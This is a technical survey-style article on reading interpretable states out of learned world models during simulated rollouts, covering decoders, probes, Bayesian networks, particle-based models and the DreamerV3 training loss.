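# Extracting interpretable state representations from learned world models during simulated rollouts

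## World models, simulated rollouts and latent states

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. Robots, driving systems and game-playing programs use world models to try out actions in simulation before taking them. Most recent world models represent each simulated state as a vector of numbers that people can't read directly. Interpreting the simulation means turning the vector at a chosen step into something a person can understand, such as a picture, a named quantity or a sentence.

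*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a robot arm that has to put an unfamiliar object into a container. A pretrained policy, the network that normally chooses the arm's actions, proposes five short sequences of movements. The controller adds eight stock movements, such as moving left or closing the gripper, and a world model simulates ten steps of each of the 13 candidates. A decoder converts the world model's internal vectors into images of the simulated steps. Another network scores the images for progress on the instruction, and the arm carries out the highest-scoring candidate. On objects that the policy had not seen in training, success rose from 23.75% to 66.25% of trials.

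A person standing beside the arm may want to know, before it moves, what the model predicts at step 5 of each plan, such as whether the gripper has reached the object or is about to push something off the table. With this controller, the person could look at 13 images, and would have time to because each decision takes about 13 seconds. Other systems provide less to look at. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), an arm picks up a cup of water for a guest, which it could do by the handle or with its fingers in the water. The system samples 100 plans, groups them into six and simulates 64 steps of each, a little over four seconds of motion. A language model then describes each plan as a whole, so the person learns how the arm will hold the cup but not what the model predicts at step 5.

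### The parts of a world model

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, a survey of the field, give three marks of a world model: it takes actions as input, it can run on its own output for many steps, and somebody uses its predictions to make decisions. The inside varies a great deal. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, tried to write down what the varieties share, because interpretability researchers kept rebuilding the same tools for each new model. Their open-source library, WorldModelLens, requires four functions of every model:

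- The encoder takes an observation, together with the memory of earlier steps, and returns a probability distribution over latent codes.
- The transition function takes the current latent state and an action and advances the memory by one step.
- The initial state is the memory before any observation has come in.
- The sampling function draws one particular code from the distribution.

A latent state is the internal vector, or set of variables, that the model uses to represent the situation at one time step. In WorldModelLens, it consists of the memory and the code.

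Five further functions, called heads, are optional. All of them take the latent state as input. A decoder produces an observation, a reward head predicts the reward at that step, and a continuation head gives the probability that the episode goes on. A policy head chooses an action, and a value head estimates the reward still to come. Each model in the library carries a declaration of the heads it has:

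| Model | Decoder | Reward | Continuation | Policy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2, DreamerV3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DreamerV1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| PlaNet | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| IRIS | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ha and Schmidhuber's model | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| TD-MPC2 | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Decision Transformer | no | no | no | yes | no |
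| I-JEPA | no | no | no | no | no |

The Dreamer agents learn to act by training inside their own simulations, and PlaNet is an earlier planner from the same line of work. I-JEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a kind of model that predicts encodings of observations rather than the observations themselves. It has no decoder to reconstruct observations, and neither does MuZero, which plays board games at a superhuman level.

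A readout is any procedure that turns a latent state into something a person can understand. A model's heads are readouts that come with it, and they differ in how much they show. A decoder shows the scene, while a value head might show only that plan 4 is worth less than plan 7, which helps in choosing a plan but not in finding out what goes wrong in plan 4.

The list works well as a checklist. There is little evidence so far for WorldModelLens's larger claim that one analysis will run on every kind of world model. The software is an early version, and some of its adapters re-implement a model without loading the published weights. The only case study compares attention with attribution inside I-JEPA, which takes no actions, so it does not test the rollout functions.

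### From observations to a rollout

A rollout is a trajectory that the model simulates by feeding its own predicted state back into itself, with no new observations. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, sets out the equations in a form that covers many current models. Write $x_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action, $h_t$ for the memory and $z_t$ for the latent code. While observations are coming in, the model repeats two operations:

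$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The function $H$ updates the memory from the last code and the last action. The encoder $q$ then looks at the new observation and gives a distribution, from which the model draws the new code. Suppose the observations stop at time $t$. The model goes on, for $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so forth, with

$$h_{t+k} = H(h_{t+k-1}, \hat z_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}), \qquad \hat z_{t+k} \sim p(z \mid h_{t+k})$$

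starting from $\hat z_t = z_t$. The memory update is the same function as before. The one change is in the source of the code: $p$, which has only the memory to go on, has taken the place of $q$, which also had $x$. A latent state computed with the help of the real observation at that step is an observed latent (statisticians call it the posterior). One predicted without that observation is a simulated latent (the prior). $H$ and $p$ together make up the dynamics model, the part that maps a latent state and an action to the next latent state. The number $k$ of simulated steps since the last real observation is the rollout depth.

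The latent state at step 5 of a plan depends on the model's input history up to the last real observation, five actions, and five random draws. A poor prediction at step 2 affects the predictions at steps 3, 4 and 5, because no new camera image arrives to correct it. When a robot compares several plans, every rollout starts from the same history but uses its own sequence of actions, as the equations in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) show. Any difference between two plans at step 5 therefore comes from the actions or the random draws.

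Training in the Dreamer family pushes $p$ towards $q$ by penalising the divergence between the two distributions at each step of real experience. This is why a decoder fitted to observed latents usually produces sensible images from simulated ones too, although the match is never perfect. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) measures the distance between the simulated and observed latents for the same moment, on a scale where 1 means they are as far apart as the latents of two unrelated situations.

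A model that joins a deterministic memory to a random code in this way is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Other models keep no running memory but make the same substitution. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (Hegde, Popov and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeWAM, a robot model from NVIDIA that predicts the next latent from the latents of the last three frames and the actions between them. To roll forward, it drops the oldest latent and appends its own prediction. After one step, one of the three latents in its input is simulated, and after three steps all of them are.

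### True state, represented state, reported state

When a picture of step 5 appears on a screen, it is easy to confuse three states, which can all differ. The first is the true state of the world at that step, such as where the cup would really be. The second is the state the model represents, such as where the latent vector places the cup. The third is the state the readout shows, such as where the cup appears in the picture.

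*When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (2026) writes the whole chain as one formula for a rollout of $n$ steps:

$$\hat x_n = \Pi\, D\, F^n\, E(o_0)$$

From right to left, $E$ encodes the first observation $o_0$, $F$ advances the latent state $n$ times, $D$ decodes the result, and $\Pi$ extracts the physical quantities. The analysis includes a separate error term for the readout, which is zero when the model already works in named coordinates such as position and momentum. When the model works from images, the decoder and readout can contribute more error than any other part of the chain.

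Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, describe a gap between the true state and the state a model represents. They trained a world model on 200 simulated control tasks. When shown a maze with an unfamiliar layout, such a model may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a maze from the training data. This error occurs at depth 0, before the dynamics model has predicted any steps, and the rollout then proceeds through the wrong maze. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety risks, notes that if the internal state loses an obstacle's location, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. A faithful readout of that state would also show a clear path, even though the robot would hit the obstacle.

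LeWAM shows the other kind of gap, between the represented state and the reported one. Hegde and colleagues added task-irrelevant moving objects to each scene and tested whether the latent state tracked them. They used probes, small models fitted to predict one named quantity from frozen latent states, and scored them by R². R² is one minus the ratio of the predictions' mean squared error to the variance of the true values, so a perfect probe scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. On held-out data, R² can be negative, which means the probe did worse than guessing the average.

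Averaged over six tasks, the probes recovered the positions of the robot and the relevant objects with an R² of 0.80, compared with 0.00 for the irrelevant objects (the table reports negative scores as zero). As a control, Hegde and colleagues fitted the same probes to shuffled targets, and these all scored at or below zero. They then trained a decoder on the frozen model. In decoded rollouts of a block-lifting task, the irrelevant boxes were sometimes missing and sometimes in the wrong place. The researchers attributed this to the decoder hallucinating, which is plausible because every training scene for that task contained two such boxes, so a decoder could learn to draw them without information about their positions. The latent may still hold a faint trace of those positions, since the probes could detect only linearly encoded information and their predictions on this task had a correlation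 of 0.16 with the true positions. Either way, someone relying on the decoded images would have thought the model was tracking boxes that it had largely discarded.

Comparing decoded images is an easy way to narrow down where an error came from. *Mind the Gap* (2026) trains one decoder on frozen latents and applies it to both the observed and the simulated latent for the same future moment. If the image from the observed latent is good and the image from the simulated latent is bad, the dynamics model is the likely source of the error. If both are bad, the encoder or the decoder is at fault, and a probe can help determine which.

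The latent state also need not represent a single definite situation. Zidan and colleagues point out that when the robot cannot see everything, the latent state has to be something like a belief, inferred from the history. If a cup has gone behind a box, the latent state may cover several possible positions, and a readout that returns only one hides the others.

### Why the intermediate steps matter

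Many planners score a plan only by where it ends. *LaLa-World* (2026) introduces planning with the example of moving a cup from the hand to a table while avoiding nearby objects. Its planner scores each candidate plan by the squared distance between the final predicted latent and the encoding of a goal image. This score does not depend directly on the intermediate steps, so a plan that brushes past a full glass can score the same as one that stays well clear of it if both end in the same place.

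Side effects of this sort are the clearest reason to examine the middle of a rollout. During training, *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the safety of an imagined path at a randomly chosen step, which on average covers every step. Human operators have also wanted to check intermediate steps for years. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for remotely operated robots, a fall while climbing out of a car would have lost the competition. One team inspected a preview of the next motions before letting the robot move, according to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). That kind of preview animates motions that a planner has already worked out, while a world model can also predict what will happen to the glass.

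Branching is another reason to read rollouts at every step. Different random draws can lead to different futures even when the start and actions are the same. For example, the object may stay in the gripper in one rollout and slip in another. Hansen and Wang run the prediction several times with different random seeds, measure how much the results disagree, and treat high disagreement as a sign that longer rollouts will diverge from that point. Reading several rollouts at every step shows where they diverge, while a single rollout read at step 10 shows only one branch.

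Inspecting a rollout step by step can also help find where a plan, or the simulation of it, goes wrong. Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *MEND*, count a rollout as sound only if every one of its states is reachable under the actions taken. The probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so one impossible step makes the whole rollout impossible. In their maze example, the simulated agent has drifted by step 17 into a part of the maze that the real agent never visits. The latent at that step looks statistically ordinary and decodes to an ordinary picture of a maze. The picture alone gives no reason to suspect an error, but someone who went through the steps in order could look for a jump between states.

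Inspecting the intermediate states of a rollout can also keep a good plan from being rejected. A gripper may have to move away from an object to line up for the grasp, so a sound plan can look worse halfway through. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested a planner that looked five steps ahead and scored each plan by how close it came to a target. Even with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty, so the fault lay in the score. Scoring only the distance at step 5 penalizes a plan that has to move away first, and a picture of the gripper lining up would explain the low score.

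### Choosing a readout

Without a readout, one can rarely look up the cup's height in a single number of the latent vector. Training rewards good predictions, and many different arrangements of the numbers predict equally well. The coordinates of a learned latent state therefore need not correspond to named physical variables, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) stresses. How to recover these variables depends on what the model provides.

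| Route | Model features that call for it | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Named variables | The state already consists of variables with known meanings, as in a Bayesian network or an object-based model | Values or probabilities |
| Built-in decoder | The model has a decoder that it learned together with its latent states | An image or game board |
| Added decoder | There is no decoder, but observations are on file to pair with the latents | An image or game board |
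| Probe | Any latent state, if true values of the quantity are available for some steps | One number or category |
| Translator | Sequences of latent states, if people can write descriptions of what happened | A sentence |

The upper rows take less effort because the model's developers have already done the work. Some world models already produce images. The one used by the humanoid robot in *WB-RSI* (2026) predicts future camera frames for each candidate action. An added decoder needs training but no labels, since the observations are the targets. *LaLa-World* adds a 12-layer decoder that turns predicted latents into images and plays no part in training the world model. A probe needs measured values, which are readily available in a simulator but not in a real kitchen. A translator, a network that maps a sequence of latent states to a description in words, needs the most human effort. Wu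 and colleagues wrote the descriptions for theirs by hand.

Probes and decoded images also fail in different ways, which is a good reason to use both. A probe recovers only the variables someone chose to test for, so it can miss a glass on the table that a decoded image might show. But a decoded image can also contain things that the latent does not, such as the boxes in LeWAM's decoded rollouts, which the probes gave reason to doubt.

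### What to record during a rollout

These readouts can be applied after a rollout only if it was recorded. The essential items to record are the latent states, indexed by step, the actions and the random seeds.

For the latents, this means recording both the memory and the code at every depth, and preferably the distribution from which the model drew the code, which shows what else it could have drawn. WorldModelLens stores each internal value under its name and time step and labels every trajectory as real, imagined or planned. The labels matter because observed and simulated latents have the same shape, so nobody can tell them apart in an unlabeled file. Recording everything is slow: on I-JEPA, Challagundla and colleagues measured 1,360 milliseconds per step with full recording, against about 203 without. In a running robot, it therefore makes sense to save only the latent state and leave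 the inner layers for later study.

The record should include the actions and the length of a step, which varies from model to model. One step of LeWAM covers five of the robot's control steps, so a rollout of depth 5 covers 25 control steps.

Saving the random seeds makes it possible to repeat a rollout. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) altered a model's internal state at one step and followed the consequences. It used the same actions and random noise in the altered and unaltered rollouts, and repeated each comparison with three set seeds. Otherwise, a difference eight steps later might have been due to chance. The real observations before the rollout must be saved too. In these tests, DreamerV3 took in 64 real frames before it began to simulate, and its memory depends on all of them. Wu and colleagues avoided random draws by taking the most likely prediction at each step,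 which makes a rollout repeatable but shows only one possible future.

If the robot carries out one of its plans, the camera frames from those steps should be saved in the same file. Encoding these frames gives the observed latents, which can be compared with the simulated latents at each depth. The agreement between the two is called latent rollout consistency. For the arm with 13 candidate plans, this checks only the plan that was carried out. The other twelve can be checked only in a simulator that can restart from the same moment.

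## Reading named variables in Bayesian networks and object-based models

Some world models have a state that people can read as it stands, because each part of it already has a name. The clearest case is the Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows. The variables with arrows pointing to a given variable are its parents. Each variable has a table that lists the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The arrows never form a loop, and multiplying the tables together gives the probability of a complete situation:

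$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A world model also has to represent change over time. *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Murphy, 2002) describes the usual way to do this with two networks. The first covers the initial time step. The second spans two successive steps and specifies how each variable depends on its parents in the same step or the one before. Repeating the second network, which Murphy calls unrolling, extends the model to any number of steps. Every copy uses the same probability tables, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the rollout. Actions are extra parent variables whose values the planner sets.

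In such a network, the hidden variables at one step are the latent state and the transition tables are the dynamics model. One of Murphy's examples forecasts the yield of a wheat field from nine variables per step, including temperature, precipitation, leaf area and mildew. Anyone can check for mildew at the sixth simulated step by looking up that step's mildew variable.

### A door, a sensor and two pushes

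Suppose a robot has to get through a door that is open with probability 0.5. A sensor reads "open" with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is closed. A push opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and shuts an open door with probability 0.1.

The sensor reads "closed". Bayes' rule gives the probability that the door is open anyway:

$$P(\text{open} \mid \text{"closed"}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8} = 0.111$$

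This is an observed latent, since it uses the reading. The robot now simulates pushing the door without looking at the sensor again. If $p_k$ is the probability that the door is open after $k$ pushes, then

$$p_{k+1} = 0.9\,p_k + 0.8\,(1-p_k)$$

which gives 0.811 after one push and 0.881 after two. These are simulated latents at depths 1 and 2, and they need no decoder or probe because the latent is already the answer. The formula also shows how quickly the sensor reading stops mattering. Had the sensor read "open", the probability would have started at 0.818 and reached 0.888 after two pushes, almost the same as 0.881.

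The network can also be queried about the past. Suppose the door is open at step 2. The probability that it was already open at step 1 is

$$P(\text{open}_1 \mid \text{open}_2) = \frac{0.811 \times 0.9}{0.881} = 0.828$$

Someone checking the plan will care more about the case where it fails. The door ends up closed with probability 0.119. In that case, the same calculation gives a probability of 0.682 that the door was open at step 1, so the most likely explanation of a failure is that the second push shut an open door. This suggests a better plan, in which the robot reads the sensor after the first push and pushes again only if the reading is "closed". The door then ends up open with probability 0.924, assuming that a door nobody pushes stays as it is.

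Interventions are a different kind of query, computed by deleting the arrows into a variable and setting its value by hand. If someone tampers with the sensor so that it always reads "closed", the same reading no longer carries information about the door, and the probability that the door is open returns to 0.5. Actions in a rollout are also interventions, because the planner chooses them. The difference between simulating a push, which gives 0.811 at step 1, and simulating a wait, which gives 0.111, is the effect of the push.

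A Bayesian network can give wrong answers about interventions if its arrows point the wrong way. For example, a network with an arrow from the sensor reading to the door can reproduce exactly the same records as one with an arrow from the door to the reading. In the reversed network, the sensor reads "closed" with probability 0.45, and the door is open with probability 0.111 after "closed" and 0.818 after "open". This network would wrongly predict that forcing the sensor to read "closed" changes the probability that the door is open. Choosing between the two networks requires an experiment or knowledge of how sensors work, because both fit the records equally well.

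### Where the names come from

Murphy says these networks are popular partly because they are easy to interpret. The door example is plainly easy to interpret, but a designer chose the names, and the mathematics would work just as well without them.

Ten yes-or-no variables can be merged into a single variable with 1,024 values, whose transition table has over a million entries, without changing the model's predictions. Murphy advises against this because the merged version is hard to interpret and the original probabilities are hard to recover from the products in its table. For example, state 613 might mean that the door is open, the gripper is empty and the light is off, but nobody could tell that from the number.

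Hidden variables that a program learns from data also lack names. Suppose the only data are a log of pushes and sensor readings, and a program fits a network with one hidden variable that takes two values, labeled something like 0 and 1. Swapping the two labels throughout the tables gives a network that fits the log equally well. With ten values, there are 3,628,800 equivalent labelings. The door's labels are easy to restore, but only because the sensor readings already have names. The value that usually produces "open" readings is presumably "open".

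A less obvious problem is that a learned network may fit the data with different probabilities from the original network's. Suppose the log contains one reading from each of many doors, and 55% of the readings are "open". The original network predicts this, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. So does a network in which only one door in ten is open, and the sensor reads "open" for every open door and half of the closed ones. But after a "closed" reading, the original network gives a probability of 0.111 that the door is open, and the alternative gives zero. Three independent readings of each door would determine all three probabilities, apart from the swapping of labels.

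Even then, the hidden variable is whatever makes the readings of one door resemble each other, which could be the door or sunlight falling on the sensor. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the variable with the true state of some doors, which is the same kind of evidence a probe needs. A name that a designer chose before training offers limited protection. If nobody measured mildew in the training data, training can make the variable called "mildew" represent anything that improves the fit. A person may also mean something different by "open" than the designer did.

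A network's structure therefore lets us query any variable at any step, but a designer or measurements must establish what each variable refers to.

### What exact answers cost

The door has one hidden variable, so exact calculation is trivial. With more variables, the calculation has to track how they depend on each other. Murphy proves that predicting the future requires only the variables with an arrow into the next step, which are five of the nine in the wheat network. But it requires a probability for every combination of their values, which means about a million numbers for 20 yes-or-no variables and about a billion for 30.

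A network with few arrows between its variables can still be hard to compute exactly. On a freeway, the traffic on each stretch of road directly affects only the neighboring stretches, but after a few steps a jam at one end has affected the whole road, and every stretch is correlated with every other. Large networks therefore need approximations, which affect the readings in different ways.

The approximation that Murphy calls Boyen-Koller stores separate probabilities for groups of variables and treats the groups as independent. Suppose an object is either in the gripper or on the table, with probability 0.5 each. If the two probabilities are stored separately, they imply a 0.25 chance that the object is in both places and a 0.25 chance that it is in neither. The individual probabilities are correct, but the joint probabilities are wrong, and this error can make the individual probabilities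 wrong at the next step.

When a robot is tracking the world through its sensors, such errors need not build up. Murphy bounds the expected error by the error that one approximation adds, divided by the rate at which the influence of past states fades. New observations and random dynamics both reduce old errors. The worst case is a system with no observations and deterministic dynamics, where the error grows over time. A rollout has no observations, and much of what a robot simulates is close to deterministic, since a cup on a table mostly stays there. An approximation that works well in tracking may therefore do worse in simulation.

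Another shortcut is to keep only the most probable histories. The door has eight possible histories over steps 0, 1 and 2, and the most likely one (closed, open, open) has a probability of 0.64. A program that kept only this history would report that the door is certainly open at step 2 and miss the 0.119 chance of failure. This makes the shortcut a bad choice for finding accidents, because it discards unlikely events first.

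Sampling avoids this bias. The program simulates many rollouts and counts how many end with the door open. With 100 rollouts, the estimate of 0.881 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is good enough for most purposes. Questions about failures are harder to answer because only about 12 of the 100 rollouts end with the door closed and can be used. If an accident has a probability of one in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in any of the 100 rollouts.

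### Many world models for the same behavior

A designer who can choose the variables has more freedom than one might expect, and Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) studied how much in *AI in a vat*. They consider an operator who wants to test an AI agent in a simulated world before releasing it. The simulation should be as efficient as possible without the agent being able to tell it from the original. The agent's only contact with the world is through the actions it sends and the outcomes it receives. Rosas and colleagues define the agent's interface as the probabilities of outcome sequences given action sequences.

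Their definition of a world model is correspondingly broad. Any sequence of states that generates the interface counts, provided that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next outcome and that future actions cannot affect earlier states. Very different models can satisfy this definition for the same interface.

The paper's example is a robot with a deck of cards. At each step the robot either moves the top card to the bottom or shuffles the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. One world model tracks the complete order of the cards. Rosas and colleagues count 13!, or about 6.2 billion, possible orders, which is right for a deck of 13 cards, but a full deck of 52 has about 8 × 10⁶⁷. The other model tracks only how many red and black cards have appeared since the last shuffle, which takes roughly 13², or 169, states.

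Both models have readable variables, but they are useful for different questions. The first shows where the queen of hearts is at step 5 of a rollout. The second shows what the robot could have learned from the colors it has seen, but does not include the queen of hearts.

The example needs a correction, because the two counts are enough only for the first pass through the deck. If the robot keeps moving cards without shuffling, the colors repeat in the same order, so an exact model has to remember that order. For a deck with six red and seven black cards, that takes 3,431 states. This is many more than 169 but still a tiny fraction of 6.2 billion, so the point of the example still holds.

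The usual way to shrink a model is to merge states that behave alike, which is called bisimulation. Two states can be merged if, under every action, they give each outcome the same probability and lead to each merged group with the same probability. In the card example, swapping the queen of hearts with the three of diamonds doesn't change the pattern of colors, because both cards are red. Merging all orders with the same pattern reduces the 6.2 billion states to 1,716. The smaller model no longer distinguishes between cards of the same color, but it is still recognizable as a deck of cards.

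Merging states that behave alike does not always produce the smallest possible model. Suppose states A, B, C and D all behave differently, so none can be merged. Suppose also that for every future sequence of actions and outcomes, the probability from D equals the probability from A, plus that from C, minus that from B. D is then redundant, because the other three determine its predictions. One could delete D and replace "in state D" with weights of 1 on A, 1 on C and −1 on B.

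Rosas and colleagues show that if negative weights are allowed, a finite model with this kind of redundancy can always be reduced to one with fewer states that still gives the correct outcome probabilities. But a weight of −1 can't be the probability of being in a state, so nobody can draw a sample trajectory from such a model, and there is no situation to read at, say, step 5.

This is the paper's trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. It is a mathematical result about models that reproduce an interface exactly, and the paper does not measure whether trained networks become harder to read as they shrink. Not every reduction makes a model less readable, since most people would rather look through 1,716 color patterns than 6.2 billion orders. The trade-off arises when the search for the smallest model goes beyond merging.

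### What an agent could know

Many of these models contain information that the agent could never obtain, such as the order of the cards just after a shuffle. An agent's own world model can use only past actions and outcomes. Rosas and colleagues call models with this restriction predictive, and the ε-transducer is the unique smallest predictive model.

Each state of the ε-transducer is a group of all the histories that give the same outcome probabilities for every future sequence of actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging equivalent states in any predictive model produces the ε-transducer, whatever hidden causes the original model included. In the door example, the state is the probability that the door is open, so two histories that both lead to 0.811 count as the same state. In the card example, the ε-transducer is the model with 3,431 states. This is about twice the number of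 color patterns (1,716) because the model also has to represent partial knowledge, such as having seen two red cards and nothing else.

The ε-transducer is unique only up to relabeling, so it does not supply names, but it does limit what a readout could recover. The card robot has seen only colors, so nothing in its history could distinguish the queen of hearts from any other red card. A decoder attached to its world model might still draw a queen of hearts, much as LeWAM's decoder drew boxes that the model had largely discarded.

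For a real robot with a camera, nobody can list the histories and group them, and a trained model only approximates the right predictions. But before trusting a readout of some quantity, one can still use the idea to check whether the model's inputs could have revealed that quantity at all.

### Running a model backwards

Accident investigations usually start from the bad outcome and work back to its causes. Rosas and colleagues call using a world model in this way reverse interpretability. The most convenient tool would be a model that runs backwards, taking a state and the action that led to it and returning the probabilities of the previous state. They prove that such a model works only if the other actions, earlier or later, provide no further information about that previous state.

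Moving the top card to the bottom meets this condition because the robot can undo the move. Shuffling can break it. If the deck started in a known order, its order just before the shuffle depends on how many cards the robot had moved, which the shuffled deck no longer shows. If the robot could move the bottom card to the top instead of shuffling, the model would be reversible.

The door also fails the test if the robot can wait instead of pushing. If the robot pushes twice and the door is open at step 2, the probability that it was already open at step 1 is 0.828. If the robot waits and then pushes, that probability is 0.123. The final state and the last action are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on these could give both probabilities.

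The network gets both right because it combines the later event with the forward probability at step 1, which is 0.811 after a push and 0.111 after a wait, instead of running backwards. Rosas and colleagues give a general method of this kind for models that can't be reversed. It updates the probabilities of the starting state as later actions and outcomes come in. Recording the distributions at each step therefore also makes it possible to work back from a failure.

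### Objects without names

Nobody can write probability tables by hand for every pixel of a video, so object-based models learn their variables from images, although their designers fix the roles of some variables in advance. *Latent Particle World Models* (Daniel, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents LPWM, which learns this way from unlabeled video.

LPWM represents each frame as a set of particles and a background. The encoder cuts the image into square patches and proposes one particle for each, so a 128 × 128 image with patches 16 pixels wide gives 64 particles. Six numbers in each particle have fixed roles: two for its position, two for its height and width, one for which particles it covers, and one for its transparency. Another vector encodes what the area around the particle looks like.

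The six numbers keep their roles because of how the decoder uses them. A small network turns each particle's appearance vector into a picture with a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the particle. Fixed graphics operations then scale the picture to the particle's size, paste it at the particle's position, and combine overlapping pictures according to depth and transparency. If the position is wrong, the picture lands in the wrong place and the training error goes up. The appearance vector is interpreted by a learned network instead, so its individual numbers have no such constraint and could mean anything.

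The dynamics model predicts the same quantities for each future frame, so a person can read positions and boxes at any rollout depth. The model gives a best guess and a variance for each. When the robot arm is choosing between plans, one could check at every step whether the box around the gripper overlaps the box around a glass.

| Part of the latent state | What can be read without labels | What is still missing |
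|---|---|---|
| Position | Where the particle is in the image | What it is, and where it is in the room |
| Height and width | A box around it | Whether the box contains an object or part of one |
| Mask | Which pixels belong to it | The same |
| Depth | What covers what | The physical distance |
| Transparency | How visible it is | Whether an invisible object is hidden or gone |
| Appearance vector | Very little | Color, material, type of object |

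This readable structure did not make the predictions worse, at least on scenes like those tested. Daniel and colleagues compared LPWM with a model that has the same architecture and number of parameters but uses plain image patches instead of particles. They measured the visible difference between predicted and real frames, where lower is better. On videos of a robot pushing blocks around a table, with the robot's actions given, LPWM scored 0.037 over 15 predicted frames and the patch model scored 0.038. On another robot dataset, over 44 frames, the scores were 0.083 and 0.111. LPWM needs recurring kinds of scene and a camera that moves little. The scores compare whole images, so they don't show how closely the particles correspond to real objects.

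The same particle may represent different objects at different steps of a rollout, because each particle can move only within a region around its original patch. When an object travels further, its features pass to a neighboring particle. A cup that slides across the table may be particle 12 at step 2 and particle 14 at step 6, so a person following the cup has to match particles by appearance and position. An earlier version of the model tracked particles from frame to frame, but Daniel and colleagues dropped the tracking because it required objects to move only slightly between frames and could not naturally handle new objects entering the scene.

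One object may also consist of several particles, and with two cameras it will have separate particles for each view. Someone could name the particles in the first frame by hand and carry the names forward by matching particles across frames. Given enough labeled examples, a probe on the appearance vectors could name the particles in many scenes.

The causes of motion are also unnamed. At each step, LPWM draws a random vector of seven numbers for each particle, called a latent action, to account for movement that the current state doesn't determine. A latent action might correspond to the gripper closing or a ball starting to roll. To control a robot with the model, Daniel and colleagues had to train another network on recordings with known actions to convert latent actions into real ones.

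LPWM has no variable for whether a door is open. If it simulated the robot's two pushes, a person could watch the box around the door get narrower as the door swung away, but would have to decide how narrow counts as open.

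## Decoding rollouts in recurrent state-space models

In most world models, the latent state is a long vector rather than a set of particles with readable positions, so researchers usually decode it into an image to inspect it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this in *World Models* for two video games, a car race and a shooting game based on Doom. Their model has two networks, trained one after the other. An autoencoder compresses each frame into a short code (32 numbers for the race, 64 for Doom) and reconstructs the frame from it. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicts the next code from the memory, the current code and the action. To show a rollout, Ha and Schmidhuber ran the predicted codes through the autoencoder's decoder.

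That decoder receives the code but not the memory, so its pictures leave out anything that only the memory holds. For example, a single frame of Doom shows a fireball but not which way it is flying. The memory does hold useful information. In the car race, a controller that used only the code averaged 632 points, and one that also used the memory averaged 906.

### Memory, code and heads

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, as part of the planner PlaNet. They trained all the networks together and gave the decoder both the memory and the code. The Dreamer agents kept this design through DreamerV3. Its world model has the memory update $H$, the encoder $q$, which uses the observation, and the prediction $p$, which has only the memory. It also has three heads:

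$$\begin{aligned}
\hat x_t &\sim p(x \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{image}\\
\hat r_t &\sim p(r \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{reward}\\
\hat c_t &\sim p(c \mid h_t, z_t) && \text{whether the episode continues}
\end{aligned}$$

PlaNet has the same parts except for the last head. Its memory has 200 numbers and its code has 30, each drawn from a normal distribution. DreamerV3's code consists of categorical variables, each of which takes one value from a fixed list. They are much like the variables of a Bayesian network, but without names. DreamerV3's memory and code both grow with the size of the model. At a network width of 1,024, the memory has 8,192 numbers and each code variable has 64 possible values.

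Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues also tested PlaNet with only the random or only the deterministic part of its state. A purely random state has trouble retaining information because the model samples it again at every step, and removing the deterministic part worsened performance on all six control tasks. The agent did not learn at all without the random part, which lets the model predict more than one future for the same sequence of actions.

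A new image can affect the latent state only through the code drawn from $q$, because the memory $h_t$ at that step reflects only earlier images and actions.

### DreamerV3's loss, term by term

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe DreamerV3 in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*. Training minimizes a loss with three terms, summed over the steps of recorded sequences and averaged over codes drawn from $q$:

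$$\mathcal L = \sum_t \left(1 \cdot \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + 1 \cdot \mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathcal L_{\text{rep}}\right)$$

The prediction loss scores the three heads:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

The prediction loss is low when the heads give a high probability to the actual image, the actual reward, and whether the episode actually continued. The image term is a squared error, and it has the most influence on the latent state. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested this by preventing either the image term or the reward and value predictions from influencing the latent state, and found that DreamerV3's performance depended mainly on the image term. This makes rollouts easier to view, since the latent state has to contain most of what is in the image.

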